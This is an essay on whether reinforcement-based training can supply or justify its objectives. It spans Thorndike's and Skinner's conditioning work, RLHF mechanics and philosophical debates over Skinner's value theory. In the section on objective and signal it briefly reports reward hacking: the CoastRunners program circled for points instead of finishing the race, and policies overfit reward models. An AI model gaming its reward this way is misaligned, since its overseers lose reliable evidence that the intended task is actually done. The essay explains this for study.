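# Whether reinforcement-based training can supply or justify the objectives it is used to achieve

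## What reinforcement-based training is, and three things it might do for an objective

Reinforcement-based training is any method that makes behaviour more or less likely through its consequences. Examples include giving a dog a biscuit when it sits and adjusting a computer program so that its high-scoring outputs become more frequent. Psychologists first studied the method in animals, computer scientists later built a field on it called reinforcement learning, and AI companies now use it to train chatbots. The intended objective is what the trainer wants the training to achieve. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how much the training itself can contribute to that objective.

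### Cats, rats and pigeons

In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike reported experiments in which he shut a cat in a box with a door that it could open only by working a latch. The cat did many things, and eventually one of them opened the door. When Thorndike repeatedly put the same cat back, it made the successful movement sooner, until escape was quick and simple. Thorndike saw no need to explain this by reasoning, though other writers of the time were collecting anecdotes of animals that could reason.

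Thorndike's explanation was the law of effect, which he stated in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). When an animal makes several responses to a situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur. Discomfort has the opposite effect. He thought a cat would learn fastest if the door opened one second after the right movement, and would almost certainly never learn if it had to wait 500 seconds. He defined satisfaction by the animal's behavior rather than its feelings, as a state that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. The psychologist Eliot Hearst explains that, on Thorndike's account, the cat forms only a bond between a situation and a response and does not come to expect anything.

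In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), B. F. Skinner defined a reinforcer as a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more likely, with no reference to satisfaction. The only way to find out whether something is a reinforcer is to test it. The experimenter counts how often the animal does something, makes the event depend on that behaviour, and counts again. Food is usually a reinforcer for a hungry animal. The end of a loud noise can be one too, and money is one for people because they have so often exchanged it for other things. Skinner accepted that this definition cannot explain why food strengthens behaviour, since calling food reinforcing only repeats the observation. He called the process operant conditioning because the behaviour operates on the animal's surroundings.

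Suppose an experimenter wants a hungry rat to press a lever. The rat might take days to do so by chance, so the experimenter first drops a food pellet whenever it turns towards the lever, and the rat turns that way more often. Next the rat gets a pellet only for stepping towards the lever, then only for touching it, and finally only for pressing it. This method, called shaping, reinforces successive approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants. Skinner used it to train pigeons to peck a spot on the wall, and reported that a hungry bird, once used to the apparatus, would usually do so within two or three minutes. If the food stops coming, the behaviour gradually dies out.

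None of this requires a trainer with an objective. Skinner also used a clock to feed pigeons every fifteen seconds, whatever they were doing. The pigeons took to hopping from foot to foot, turning sharply to one side, or bowing and scraping. Each bird repeated what it happened to be doing when the food arrived.

### Reward as a number

In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number rather than a food pellet. Murphy (2025) describes the standard elements in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the system is in some state, such as a position on a chessboard, and takes an action, such as a move. The action leads to a new state, and the cycle repeats. The system's policy maps states to actions. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each state and action, and the reward signal is the number delivered during training.

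A good move may pay off only much later, so the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of present and future rewards with the later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and γ (gamma) a discount factor between 0 and 1. Murphy illustrates discounting with a corridor of three cells and an exit at each end, where only the lower exit gives a reward, of 1. From the middle cell, a system can go straight down and collect the reward on its second move, or go up first, turn back, and collect it on its fourth. With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.9³, or about 0.73. With γ = 1, both are worth 1, so the system has no reason to prefer the direct route. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so both routes are worth nothing and the system has no guidance. Murphy leaves the designer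 to choose both γ and the reward function.

The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Learning algorithms approach it by trial and error. The system tries actions, and the algorithm estimates how much return followed each and adjusts the policy to make the better actions more probable. This resembles the law of effect, except that an experimenter has to discover what reinforces a rat, while a programmer writes an algorithm in which higher numbers strengthen behaviour and can attach those numbers to anything the program can measure.

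### Training language models

A chess program can receive a reward of 1 for a win, but nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for a good summary or a tactful reply. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem by replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of people's preferences. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) divides the usual procedure into three stages.

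Engineers start with a language model that has learned to continue text, then train it further on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model answers questions reasonably well and is the starting point for reinforcement-based training.

In the second stage that model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and human annotators pick the one they prefer in each pair. Picking is easier than writing, as Murphy points out, which is much of the method's appeal. The engineers then fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. No annotator ever supplies such a score, so the engineers need an assumption that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

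P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here σ is the logistic function, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. A lead of 1 for answer A raises it to 0.73, and a lead of 2 raises it to 0.88. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the algorithm reduces the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2.

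The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing, and one cannot tell from comparisons alone whether the preferred answer was good or merely less bad. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the formula also assumes that a single number can express people's preferences and that those preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

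Reinforcement learning proper comes in the third stage. The language model is now the policy, a prompt is the state, and a whole answer counts as one action. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Engineers include this penalty because a policy trained only to maximize the reward model's scores can overfit to them, producing answers that don't deserve their high scores.

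Other sources of reward can replace the annotators. A second language model can compare the answers, sometimes using a written "constitution" that describes desirable and undesirable answers, a technique that the AI company Anthropic introduced. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compare the final answer with the known one, or run the code against a set of tests, and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, and the model did very well on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Checking only the final answer does not assess the reasoning that led to it, so some developers also score the intermediate steps. The reward model, the judging language model and the answer-checking program are all graders, processes that score an AI system's outputs.

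### Objective, signal and goal

Skinner describes a mother who complains that her three-year-old whines. She is busy and tends not to respond when the child asks for something quietly, but she replies when he raises his voice. Once she gets used to the new level, she answers only still louder calls, and a little crying in his voice works even better. Skinner remarks that someone who set out to condition a child to be annoying would do very nearly the same thing.

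The mother's intended objective is a child who asks for things in an ordinary voice. The reward signal is her reply, and the reward function she applies in practice, though she never chose it, favours noise. Separately, the child may have a learned goal, which is an outcome that a trained individual or system represents and acts to bring about. He may whine to get his mother's attention, to get a biscuit, or out of habit with no outcome in view, and the whining would sound the same in each case. Skinner would have restated any claim about the child's purpose as a claim about the past, namely that the child whines because of what followed similar whining before.

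Reward hacking occurs when a trainee scores well on the reward signal while failing the intended objective. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) recounts a much-cited case in which researchers trained a program to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program steered the boat in circles, collecting a high score without ever finishing the race. Reward hacking doesn't require ingenuity, although Gabriel describes it as the discovery of "ingenious ways" to obtain reward. The whining child fits the definition above even if he has no scheme.

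Designers can sometimes prevent a bonus meant to aid learning from distorting the objective. Murphy imagines a football-playing program that gets a small bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. To prevent this, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and sets the bonus for moving from s to a new state s′ at γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole game, such bonuses change the total reward only by a constant, so repeated touching gains nothing and the best policy stays the same. This keeps the bonuses from distorting the original reward function, but doesn't ensure that the original function matches what the designer wanted.

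### Installing, specifying and justifying

Reinforcement-based training might do three things for an objective. It might install the objective, by giving the trainee a goal. It might specify the objective, by determining which goal to train for. Or it might justify the objective, by showing that the goal is worth pursuing or that the trainer may rightly impose it.

Training can install an objective without specifying what the objective should be. In another of Skinner's experiments, a pigeon got food whenever it raised its head above a line on a scale, and within a minute or two it was holding its head high. Skinner says that the choice of height was arbitrary. Even if the bird acquired a real goal of keeping its head above the line, the experimenter would have learned nothing about where to draw the line, because the same food and procedure would have worked for a line an inch lower.

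Specifying an objective does not justify it. Even if RLHF recovered exactly what the annotators prefer, that would not show that a model should be trained to satisfy those preferences. Gabriel separates the technical question of how to encode values in a machine from the normative question of which values to encode. He argues that studying what people choose or believe cannot settle the normative question, since people may be mistaken. Someone must also decide whose choices to collect. Thorndike had earlier observed that what satisfies an animal is often good for it, but not always, and he listed overeating and alcoholic intoxication among the most potent human satisfiers. A careful test could correctly identify alcohol as a reinforcer for a drinker without showing that the drinker should drink.

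A clear and unobjectionable objective also doesn't guarantee that training will achieve it. The CoastRunners program had such an objective, "finish the race," but the training failed to produce a boat that pursued it.

There are four competing views on how much of this work reinforcement can do. Skinner held that the things people call values are reinforcers, which would make questions of value part of a science of behaviour. The opposing view is that the ends must come from outside the training. People may learn from science how to change behaviour, but they have to decide on other grounds what to change it to. Many reinforcement learning researchers take reward to define the goal, so that having a purpose means maximising some expected sum of rewards. Others reply that reward shapes behaviour without becoming the trainee's goal, as a pellet can strengthen lever-pressing in a rat that never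 aims to get pellets.

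## Skinner's view that values are reinforcers

In 1953, Skinner thought that a science of behaviour could help people decide what to aim for as well as how to get it. Many people who wanted such a science expected it to supply only the means.

### Good things

Skinner put the view most briefly in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), where he applied his psychology to society as a whole. "Good things are positive reinforcers," he wrote, and the things people call bad are negative reinforcers (both remarks reprinted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2021). Behaviour is strengthened when it produces a positive reinforcer or removes a negative one. Heat is a negative reinforcer, for example, if someone who moves out of a hot sun becomes more likely to seek shade the next time.

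The philosopher William Rottschaefer (1982), in *Psychological Foundations of Value Theory*, calls Skinner's "good" a relational term, meaning that a thing is good for someone because of its effect on what that person does. Goodness is therefore not a property that a thing has by itself, like weight. Because behavioural scientists study the reinforcing effects of things, Skinner concluded that their subject is "a science of values," whereas physicists and biologists usually study things without reference to their value. Some findings of this science would concern only one person. For example, Rottschaefer (1995), in *B.F. Skinner and the Grand Inquisitor*, points out that spinach may reinforce you and not me.

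Skinner kept enjoyment out of the definition, though most people would add that spinach is good for those who enjoy it. To want something, he wrote, is to act to get it when the occasion arises. A hungry person may also feel pangs, but Skinner denied that they make her eat. He thought that going without food, together with a history of eating when hungry, produces both the pangs and the eating. This separation of reinforcers from feelings became important when philosophers looked for counterexamples.

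### The individual, other people and the culture

*Values and the Scientific Culture of Behavior Analysis* (Ruiz and Roche, 2007) assesses Skinner's ethics and describes the three kinds of values he distinguished. The first is personal good, which includes food and warmth. The definition of a reinforcer does not explain why these things reinforce people, but evolution does. People are genetically disposed to find them reinforcing because animals that worked for food were more likely to leave descendants.

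In Skinner's view, people act for the good of others because others reinforce them for it, with approval, affection or pay. He explains honesty the same way. The members of a group do better if nobody deceives them, so they approve of honest people, and their approval can keep someone honest who would have gained by lying.

The third value is the good of the culture, by which Skinner meant its survival. He compared a culture to a species. Its practices are like anatomical features, and its members carry them and pass them on. A group may adopt a practice by accident or by design. If the practice helps the group compete with other groups or cope with its surroundings, the group is more likely to survive, and the practice survives with it. A culture that induces its members to work for its survival therefore has an advantage over one that doesn't. Skinner called survival the "ultimate criterion"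 for judging a culture, so this value is also the standard for judging the practices that produce the other two.

Skinner had already imagined such a design in his novel *Walden Two* (1948), about a planned community run on behavioural principles. Its planners arrange the members' surroundings, including the ethical training of the children. *Skinner's utopia*, a 1971 article in *Time* magazine, described the novel's leading character, Frazier, as Skinner's alter ego. Skinner later said that the problem is to design a world that the people living in it will like, whether or not people as they now are would like it. The B. F. Skinner Foundation has also reprinted this remark.

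That remark makes it harder to derive an objective from the facts about reinforcement. A planner could find out what reinforces people now, but the design will change that. Two quite different communities might each raise people who like living there, so both would do well in a survey of their inhabitants. The planner also can't simply consult the community's interest, because on Skinner's own theory planners pursue whatever reinforces the planners, as the political theorist Peter Stillman (1975) observes in *The Limits of Behaviorism*. Skinner needs some standard other than contentment to choose between the two communities, and survival is the one he has.

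### Translating "ought"

Skinner thought scientists could use the word "ought." He held that a sentence beginning "You ought" is often a prediction about reinforcement. For example, "You ought to take an umbrella" can mean that you will be reinforced for taking one. That prediction rests on three claims: staying dry reinforces you, an umbrella keeps you dry in the rain, and it is going to rain. An experimenter could check the first two, and a weather forecaster could check the third.

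Skinner also recognised that a speaker may say "You ought to take an umbrella" simply to get you to take one, perhaps by making you feel guilty if you don't. He called this use of "ought" a concealed command, with no more connection to a value judgment than to a statement of fact.

Skinner analyses moral sentences in the same way. He takes "You ought to love your neighbor" to mean that other people's approval reinforces you and that your group approves of loving one's neighbour. Ruiz and Roche draw on a later behaviourist, Willard Day, for a similar example. "One should follow the rules of traffic" is based on facts about police, fines and accidents, on which people can collect data.

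The translation works well for advice about umbrellas. If you enjoy walking in the rain, the first claim is false and the advice rightly no longer applies. The translation works less well for loving one's neighbour. If a man cares nothing for approval, the first claim is false of him, and on this reading it is not true that he ought to love his neighbour. If he does want his group's approval and the group approves of persecuting the neighbours, then by the same method he ought to persecute them. Skinner accepted at least the general consequence. He called his position cultural relativism and wrote, in words that Ruiz and Roche quote, that "what is good in one culture may not be good in another."

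A member who wants to say that the group itself has gone wrong therefore needs "ought" to mean something other than what the group approves. Skinner recognized this, and wrote that the crucial issue about value concerns an "ought" that refers to a more remote consequence, by which he meant the survival of the culture.

### Purpose without a represented purpose

Skinner thought it was a mistake to describe training as getting a trainee to pursue the trainer's objective, which is what trainers usually hope to do. "We reinforce behavior in particular ways," he wrote, and "we do not give a person a purpose or an intention."

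Skinner's argument starts with a man walking down the street to post a letter. The man could walk in the same way for some other purpose, so Skinner concluded that the purpose is not a feature of the walking. Stating the purpose is a claim about causes, namely that similar walks in the past have ended with a letter in the box. The man can be wrong about his own purpose. He may post a letter and sincerely report that he came out to post it, when he actually came out because he has several times met someone important to him on the way.

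Looking for something seems harder to explain without a goal, because the thing sought is not there to act on the seeker. Skinner imagined another pigeon, trained to peck a spot on the wall of its box. When the experimenter removes the spot, the bird goes back to the usual place, raises its head and cocks its eye, and may even give a weak peck. Skinner explained this apparent search by past reinforcement. He said that the sight of the spot had become a reinforcer because it regularly preceded food, and that it had strengthened whatever movements brought the spot into view. Those movements continue for a while after the spot is gone. He thought a man opening drawers to find his glasses was doing the same sort of thing.

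Skinner's explanation can account for the pigeon's behaviour in this example, but the example doesn't rule out the rival explanation. A pigeon that remembered the spot and expected to find it would presumably also return to the usual place and cock its eye.

Skinner modeled this account on evolution. A spider, he wrote, builds a web because the webs of earlier spiders caught food and those spiders survived, not because its own web will catch food. Natural selection preserves useful traits in a species, reinforcement preserves useful acts in the life of one animal, and competition preserves useful practices in a culture. In each case, past consequences explain what people attribute to a future goal. He later named this pattern selection by consequences. In a line quoted in *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, he described it as a kind of cause "found only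 in living things, or in machines made by living things." *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* explains that neither Thorndike nor Skinner thought the animal did the selecting. The arrangement that links acts to their results selects the successful acts automatically.

### Whether this counts as purpose

A teleological explanation explains something by what it is for. In the 1960s, the philosopher Charles Taylor argued that behaviourists could not explain actions this way because their mechanistic explanations cited only the events that came before an action. In *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism*, Jon Ringen (1976) replied that Taylor had overlooked a difference between two kinds of conditioning. An earlier event does set off the response when Pavlov's dog salivates at a bell that has come before meat. In operant conditioning, however, a rat presses a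 lever because of what pressing leads to. Ringen thought this difference gave some fairly limited support to Skinner's claim that operant behaviour is "essentially the field of purpose."

Ringen found that operant explanations fit an analysis by another philosopher, Larry Wright. Roughly, on Wright's analysis an animal does B for the sake of G when two conditions hold:

1. B tends to bring about G.
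2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Lever-pressing seems to meet both of Wright's conditions for purposive behaviour, since pressing brings food and the rat presses because pressing brings food. Neither condition requires the rat to represent food. If Wright is right about purpose, Skinner can call the pressing purposive without assuming that the rat represents a goal, and he can still deny that the future causes the present, because earlier pellets strengthened the pressing.

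Porpora (1980), in *Operant Conditioning and Teleology*, rejected Ringen's conclusion, arguing that operant explanation is not teleological and therefore cannot explain the behaviour of higher animals in a way that is both economical and predictive. He also argued that the principle of operant conditioning tacitly assumes that the animal can already act for ends, and that psychologists who admit this capacity no longer need the principle.

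Suppose a rat has always pressed a lever with its right paw, and uses its nose when something blocks the paw. Skinner explains behavior in terms of classes of responses, so he can say that reinforcement strengthened lever-pressing, whichever body part the rat uses. But the two movements have little in common except that both push the lever down and produce food. If the rat itself groups them by that effect, it seems to know what it is trying to get, and saying that its responses were strengthened adds little. If the rat had occasionally pressed with its nose before, a history of reinforcement might explain the switch equally well.

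In *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology*, Ringen (1985) defended his claim that some operant behaviour is goal-directed. He argued that Wright's analysis could accommodate certain counterexamples to Porpora's. But he thought the common-sense view of these cases suggested a close connection between having a goal and having beliefs and desires, and he acknowledged that this might count against his position.

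I take the exchange to leave Skinner with a weaker kind of purpose than trainers usually want.

A rat's lever-pressing is for food in the same sense that a spider's web is for catching flies, and the web's purpose does not imply that the spider has a plan. Wright's two conditions are not enough to establish whether the rat has a learned goal.

### The sadist

If good things are whatever reinforces, then cruelty seems good for anyone it reinforces. Rottschaefer reports that three philosophers made this point in the 1970s. Gilbert Fulmer used the example of the Roman emperor Caligula, who took pleasure in other people's pain, and concluded that Skinner could not escape relativism. George Graham doubted that Skinner could escape it. Max Hocutt also considered a sadist, but his conclusion was friendlier to Skinner. He thought that values really are relative in this way and that Skinner's theory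 implies this.

Rottschaefer replies that all three misread Skinner. They treat positive reinforcers as pleasures, whereas Skinner defined reinforcers by their effect on behaviour and denied that feelings are values. Exercise, for example, may be good for a person even if it hurts.

This corrects the reading of Skinner but does not answer the objection about the sadist, which can be restated without mentioning pleasure. Suppose Caligula tortures more often when his victims scream and less often when they stay silent. Then the screams reinforce torture by Skinner's test, whatever Caligula feels. Since Skinner holds that things that reinforce are good, his view implies that the screams are good.

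Rottschaefer's other reply goes further. He argues that scientists look for general laws, so a science of values concerns the reinforcers that human beings share as a species, including food, shelter, health, family and learning. He counts these as values regardless of what a particular person or society wants, and he excludes Caligula's peculiar taste.

This would give Skinner an answer to simple relativism, but it adds a condition to his definition. He defined good things as reinforcers, without the words "shared by the species," and Rottschaefer himself counts spinach and football as values for the people they reinforce. Setting Caligula's taste aside therefore requires a reason to rank shared reinforcers above private ones. Being common makes a reinforcer a better subject for a general law, but it does not show that the reinforcer is more worth pursuing.

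Cruelty may be more than an individual quirk, since the reinforcers common to the species could include other people's injuries. Skinner suggested that when people suffer at the hands of others, their genetic endowment may lead them to attack, or to find reinforcement in "signs of having worked aggressive damage." He thought both tendencies should have had evolutionary advantages, though he was discussing people who fight back against mistreatment, not sadists.

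Rottschaefer can still appeal to why shared reinforcers reinforce. On his reading, nutritious food is valuable because it keeps the body working and so helps the species survive. This adds good functioning as a second standard. By the behavioural test, heroin is as much a reinforcer for an addict as bread is for a hungry man, and only the second standard separates them. The sadist objection therefore succeeds against the plain definition of good. Whether the larger theory can answer it depends on what survival can justify.

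### Survival as the standard

Skinner acknowledged that it is difficult to judge cultures by their survival. A practice that helps a group in one century may ruin it in another. A culture's existence today doesn't show that it is better than one that perished, perhaps under harder conditions. Survival can also conflict with almost everything else that people value. He conceded that a group might be more likely to survive if it were unhappy, or might survive only if many of its members submitted to slavery.

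Rottschaefer argues for a gentler interpretation, in which Skinner's "survival" is shorthand for the well-being and continued existence of people and societies, not just staying alive long enough to reproduce. On this reading, the aims of someone designing a culture to survive would include civil order, a healthy environment, medical care, places of learning and openness to change.

The broad reading makes the standard more attractive but less useful. Natural selection and competition between groups can explain why lasting cultures have the practices that made them last, but not why medical care should count as part of survival when a harsher society would last longer. If well-being belongs to the standard in its own right, someone has to decide how much of it to trade for a longer-lived culture, and the fact of selection doesn't settle that. If well-being counts only as a means to lasting,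 the standard again faces the problem raised by Skinner's slavery case.

#### Staddon on smoking

The psychologist John Staddon objected in 2004 that scientists cannot predict which practices will help a culture to survive. He argued that evolution is unpredictable and that a practice that looks harmful may turn out to help. His example, which Ruiz and Roche recount, comes from a study of the Czech Republic sponsored by the tobacco company Philip Morris. The study found that smokers cost the state less where it pays for health care, housing and pensions, because they die earlier, with a benefit of $1,227 per death. Staddon speculated that a society that encourages smoking, and whose members therefore live short but productive lives, might do better in the long run than one that discourages it and has to support many unproductive old people.

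In 1953 Skinner acknowledged that a designer may be unable to calculate survival value, a difficulty he called "very serious". Parents and schools might raise happier children, he wrote, without anyone knowing whether happy people are the most likely to survive. He proposed experimenting, watching the results and continuing to revise. Where knowledge runs out, he said, we can only guess, and he distinguished guessing from making a value judgment.

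That is a fair answer to part of Staddon's objection. Doctors and economists also act on uncertain forecasts, and the uncertainty doesn't show that they have the wrong aims. The Czech figure is weak evidence about survival, since it measures savings to a treasury. But experiments on whole cultures are slow. A doctor can watch a patient for a month, while a practice's effect on a culture's survival may take generations to appear, and conditions will have changed by then, so Skinner's standard gives the least guidance on the long-run questions he introduced it to answer.

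Better forecasting would not resolve every disagreement with Skinner. Even if statisticians became certain that smoking helped the culture to last, many people would still deny that schools should hand out cigarettes. They would be disputing whether helping the culture to last is enough to justify a practice.

#### Zuriff on justification

The behaviourist Gerald Zuriff made this second objection in 1987, arguing from Skinner's own premises. In Ruiz and Roche's reconstruction, Skinner starts from the claim that what a group calls good is what its members find reinforcing, and he then identifies values with reinforcers. Anyone who calls cultural survival a value for some group must therefore have evidence that survival reinforces the group's members. For many groups there is no such evidence, because their members do not regard survival for its own sake as good, so by Skinner's test survival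 is not one of their values.

Skinner could say that these people are mistaken, but he would need a standard for judging them, and he cannot use survival because that is the point in dispute. Zuriff concludes that the two sides may agree on every fact and still differ, so a science that rests on observations of behaviour cannot decide between them.

One could defend survival as a means to whatever else people value, since they need to be alive to get it. Rottschaefer argues along these lines when he calls survival and reproduction necessary conditions for achieving most other reinforcers. Stillman considers a similar defence, modelled on Thomas Hobbes, and finds it better than Skinner's own but still inadequate. It would have to start from the survival of individuals, while Skinner's standard concerns cultures. It also fits poorly with people who would rather smoke and risk cancer than give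 up cigarettes, or who would rather die than live under a government they detest. Stillman also notes that if cultures are judged by how long they last, hunter-gatherers have a strong claim to the best one, having lasted for millennia.

The defence that survival matters because it makes other good things possible also fails when people would have to give up all those things to secure it. This argument gives a slave no reason to help his culture last if he can expect nothing else he values from it. The ultimate criterion has to override other values when they conflict with it, so survival valued as a means cannot be that criterion.

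#### Skinner's admission

Skinner did not claim to have a better argument. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, he imagined someone asking why he should care whether a particular kind of economic system survives. Skinner wrote that the only honest reply seemed to be "There is no good reason why you should be concerned," and that if your culture has not convinced you that there is one, so much the worse for your culture. The B. F. Skinner Foundation gives the exchange in full. Stillman takes the reply to cover the survival of one's culture in general, which fits the part about culture.

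The admission is consistent with what Skinner had written eighteen years earlier, that people attached to happiness or freedom hesitate to accept survival as a standard and "we have no reason to urge them to do so." He thought that behaviour does not depend on first choosing a value. A man jumps out of the way of a car because his ancestors included people who jumped quickly and because moving quickly has spared him harm before, not because he has weighed life against death and chosen life. In the same way, Skinner expected designers to give more weight to survival as science revealed the remote effects of their practices, without anyone having to prove that they should.

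This explains how people might come to care about survival, but it does not answer Zuriff, who had asked what would justify the standard to those who do not care. Skinner replies to them that a culture is less likely to last if it fails to win its members over, but they can accept that prediction without accepting his standard. A culture that trained its members to care would gain their support by the same means whether it kept them free or enslaved them.

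## The view that the ends must come from outside the training

Skinner made that admission in 1971. Fifteen years earlier, the American psychotherapist Carl Rogers had argued in a debate with him that a science of behaviour cannot supply the purposes for which people use it. Rogers had developed client-centred therapy, in which the therapist tries to understand clients without directing them. The debate took place in Chicago in September 1956, at the annual meeting of the American Psychological Association, and *Science* published it that November as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (Rogers and Skinner, 1956).

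### Rogers's argument

Dooley points out in *Kuhn and Psychology* that neither man felt any need to defend the claim that behaviour can be controlled. Rogers's argument was about where the purpose of that control comes from.

Rogers argued that a scientific project starts when somebody wants something, and scientists then look for ways to get it. Once a town has decided to build a bridge, metallurgists and engineers can work out which steel and which design will carry the load, but they take the decision to build as given. He concluded that the initial purpose "always and necessarily lies outside the scope of the scientific effort" that it starts. Likewise, in a programme for controlling human behaviour, psychologists can compare forms of control only after someone has decided what the control is for.

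Rogers argued that scientists can compare goals only by some further standard, in answer to the objection that they can study goals too. In his example, a teacher wonders whether reading, writing and arithmetic are a better goal than skill in solving problems. Researchers can test which group of pupils does better at university, but if the teacher then asks whether success at university is worth having, they need another standard. At some point the teacher has to care about something that the research did not pick out.

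Rogers overstated this when he said that the endeavour can never test the value that started it. Findings can change people's minds about an end by showing that they cannot reach it or that it conflicts with other things they want. For example, engineers may find that the bridge would flood the houses it was meant to serve, and the town may then drop the plan. But the flood counts against the bridge only because the town cares about the houses.

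### Skinner's answer

Skinner replied that past experience also shapes the person who chooses. Rogers had offered evidence from psychotherapy that clients become submissive and rigid when the therapist manipulates them, and free and creative when the therapist stops controlling them. Skinner doubted that even the freer clients ever direct themselves. When the therapist gives up control, he said, it passes to "forces in other parts of the client's world," such as family, school and church. He looked for the reinforcement behind any apparently free choice, and by the same reasoning Rogers's preference for independent people presumably has its own causes.

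All of this could be true without answering Rogers's question. Skinner was explaining how people come to have their purposes, but Rogers had asked how a science could show which purpose to adopt. If one planner was raised to prize obedience and another to prize independence, a complete record of their upbringings would explain why they disagree. It would explain both views equally well, so a third person could not use it to decide which planner to follow. The same is true of beliefs. A child who says that seven times eight is fifty-six and a child who says it is fifty-four both learned their answers from somebody, but checking the answers requires doing the multiplication.

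Rogers partly obscured the strength of his case by tying it to freedom. He conceded that behaviour, studied scientifically, is best understood as the product of prior causes, but insisted that responsible choice is an equally prominent fact. Dooley concludes that the two men were talking past each other, in the way the historian Thomas Kuhn described among scientists with different standards of evidence. That fits their quarrel over freedom, in which each treated the other's facts as appearances. It fits their quarrel over ends less well, because Rogers's argument about the bridge holds even if every choice has a cause.

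Skinner faced the question more directly when they met again in 1962. Integral Life's *A Dialogue on Education and Control* (1976) preserves the opening statements. Skinner said that psychology can provide powerful ways of teaching, and asked whether it can also determine what to teach. He would not leave that question to anyone else, because he thought there is one way of knowing, whether scientists or other people use it, and he knew of no special wisdom that takes over where science stops. He then described how cultures had come to act on increasingly remote consequences. People who once hunted for an immediate meal learned to plant in spring and eat in late summer, and strong men who took what they wanted gave way to governments that got more out of people by treating them better.

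The history explains growing patience but doesn't settle what to be patient for. Still, it is fair to question whether anyone else has special wisdom about ends. Rogers called the choice of purpose subjective and gave no method for making it well. If he was right, Skinner's science cannot justify an end, but the argument doesn't show that therapists, priests or philosophers can do better.

### One body of knowledge, opposite products

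Rogers relied on evidence as well as logic. His paper from the same period, *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, listed effects that psychologists already knew how to produce. They could get many people to report, against the evidence of their eyes, that the smaller of two figures was the larger, just by leading them to think that everyone else in the group saw it that way. They could raise or lower the productivity and morale of a workforce. He thought that the interrogators who prepared prisoners for confession in the Soviet purge trials had reversed many of the principles of psychotherapy to break down a personality rather than strengthen it, though he admitted that no objective research had confirmed this.

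In a conformity study by Richard Crutchfield, the majority's opinion strongly influenced about a third of responses, but some people gave way on almost every item and others on hardly any. Those who resisted tended to be confident and unconventional, and Rogers thought they resembled children from democratic homes and pupils of accepting teachers. He inferred that educators knew fairly well how to produce such people and roughly how to produce passive followers. Educators, and more broadly the community, would have to choose which to produce.

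These findings support Rogers's claim that the knowledge doesn't determine the goal. They also suggest that a method can suit some goals better than others. If warmth and participation produce independent people and close direction produces dependent ones, a trainer who wants independence cannot use just any effective form of control.

### Chomsky on politics

The linguist Noam Chomsky was already the best-known critic of Skinner's account of language when he reviewed *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* (1971). He argued that Skinner's science is "as congenial to the libertarian as to the fascist." He found no answer in it to what Skinner's standard, the survival of a culture, would require of a designer. He asked whether a culture that changes so as to extend individual rights has survived or died, and whether anyone should have wanted Hitler's thousand-year Reich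 to survive. He also asked whether, if people turn out to want freely chosen work and freedom from the meddling of experts, the designer should give them that and reduce control.

Chomsky's most notorious example is a concentration camp so well run that nobody is ever punished, because spies and the sight of the gas ovens keep everyone obedient. He thought Skinner's scheme gave no grounds for objecting to it. That is unfair to Skinner, who counted a threat as aversive in itself. People who obey to escape a threat are under the kind of control Skinner wanted to replace, even if the threat is never carried out.

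Another of Chomsky's examples is a stronger objection to Skinner. In it, a university promotes only those who say and write what the designer of the culture approves, and it never punishes anyone else. Dissenters are still free to speak but don't get the better jobs. Because this control uses only positive reinforcement, Skinner's preference for reward over punishment gives him no reason to reject it. He could still object that a culture that silences its critics will correct fewer mistakes and survive for less time, but that objection depends on the prediction being right.

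Chomsky reached his conclusion for different reasons from Rogers. He thought the science of behavior was compatible with any politics because it had almost no content, and that Skinner's talk of reinforcement outside the laboratory only relabelled ordinary remarks about what people like. Rogers thought the science was powerful and would soon be more so. If Chomsky was wrong about the lack of content, his political conclusion could still follow from Rogers's view, since any government could use an effective technique for changing people.

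Chomsky also objected to Skinner's treatment of persuasion as a weak form of control, in which the speaker points to things the listener finds reinforcing. If persuasion worked only this way, he wrote, an argument would be just as persuasive with its steps shuffled. But a rational listener cares whether the conclusion follows. Threatening someone with torture can make him repeat that the earth stands still without changing his opinion. The objection matters particularly for justification, because someone who asks why a goal is good wants reasons he can examine, and a reward for agreeing is not such a reason.

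### Education as an ideal

In 1976, the philosopher of education A. C. Kazepides made a related case about schools in *Operant Conditioning in Education*. In the Western ideal he describes, people pursue education for its own sake. An educated person has some depth of understanding and, because of it, some autonomy. Kazepides explains autonomy as the ability to choose in the light of evidence and relevant norms. It comes in degrees, and a person can have it even if their choices are caused.

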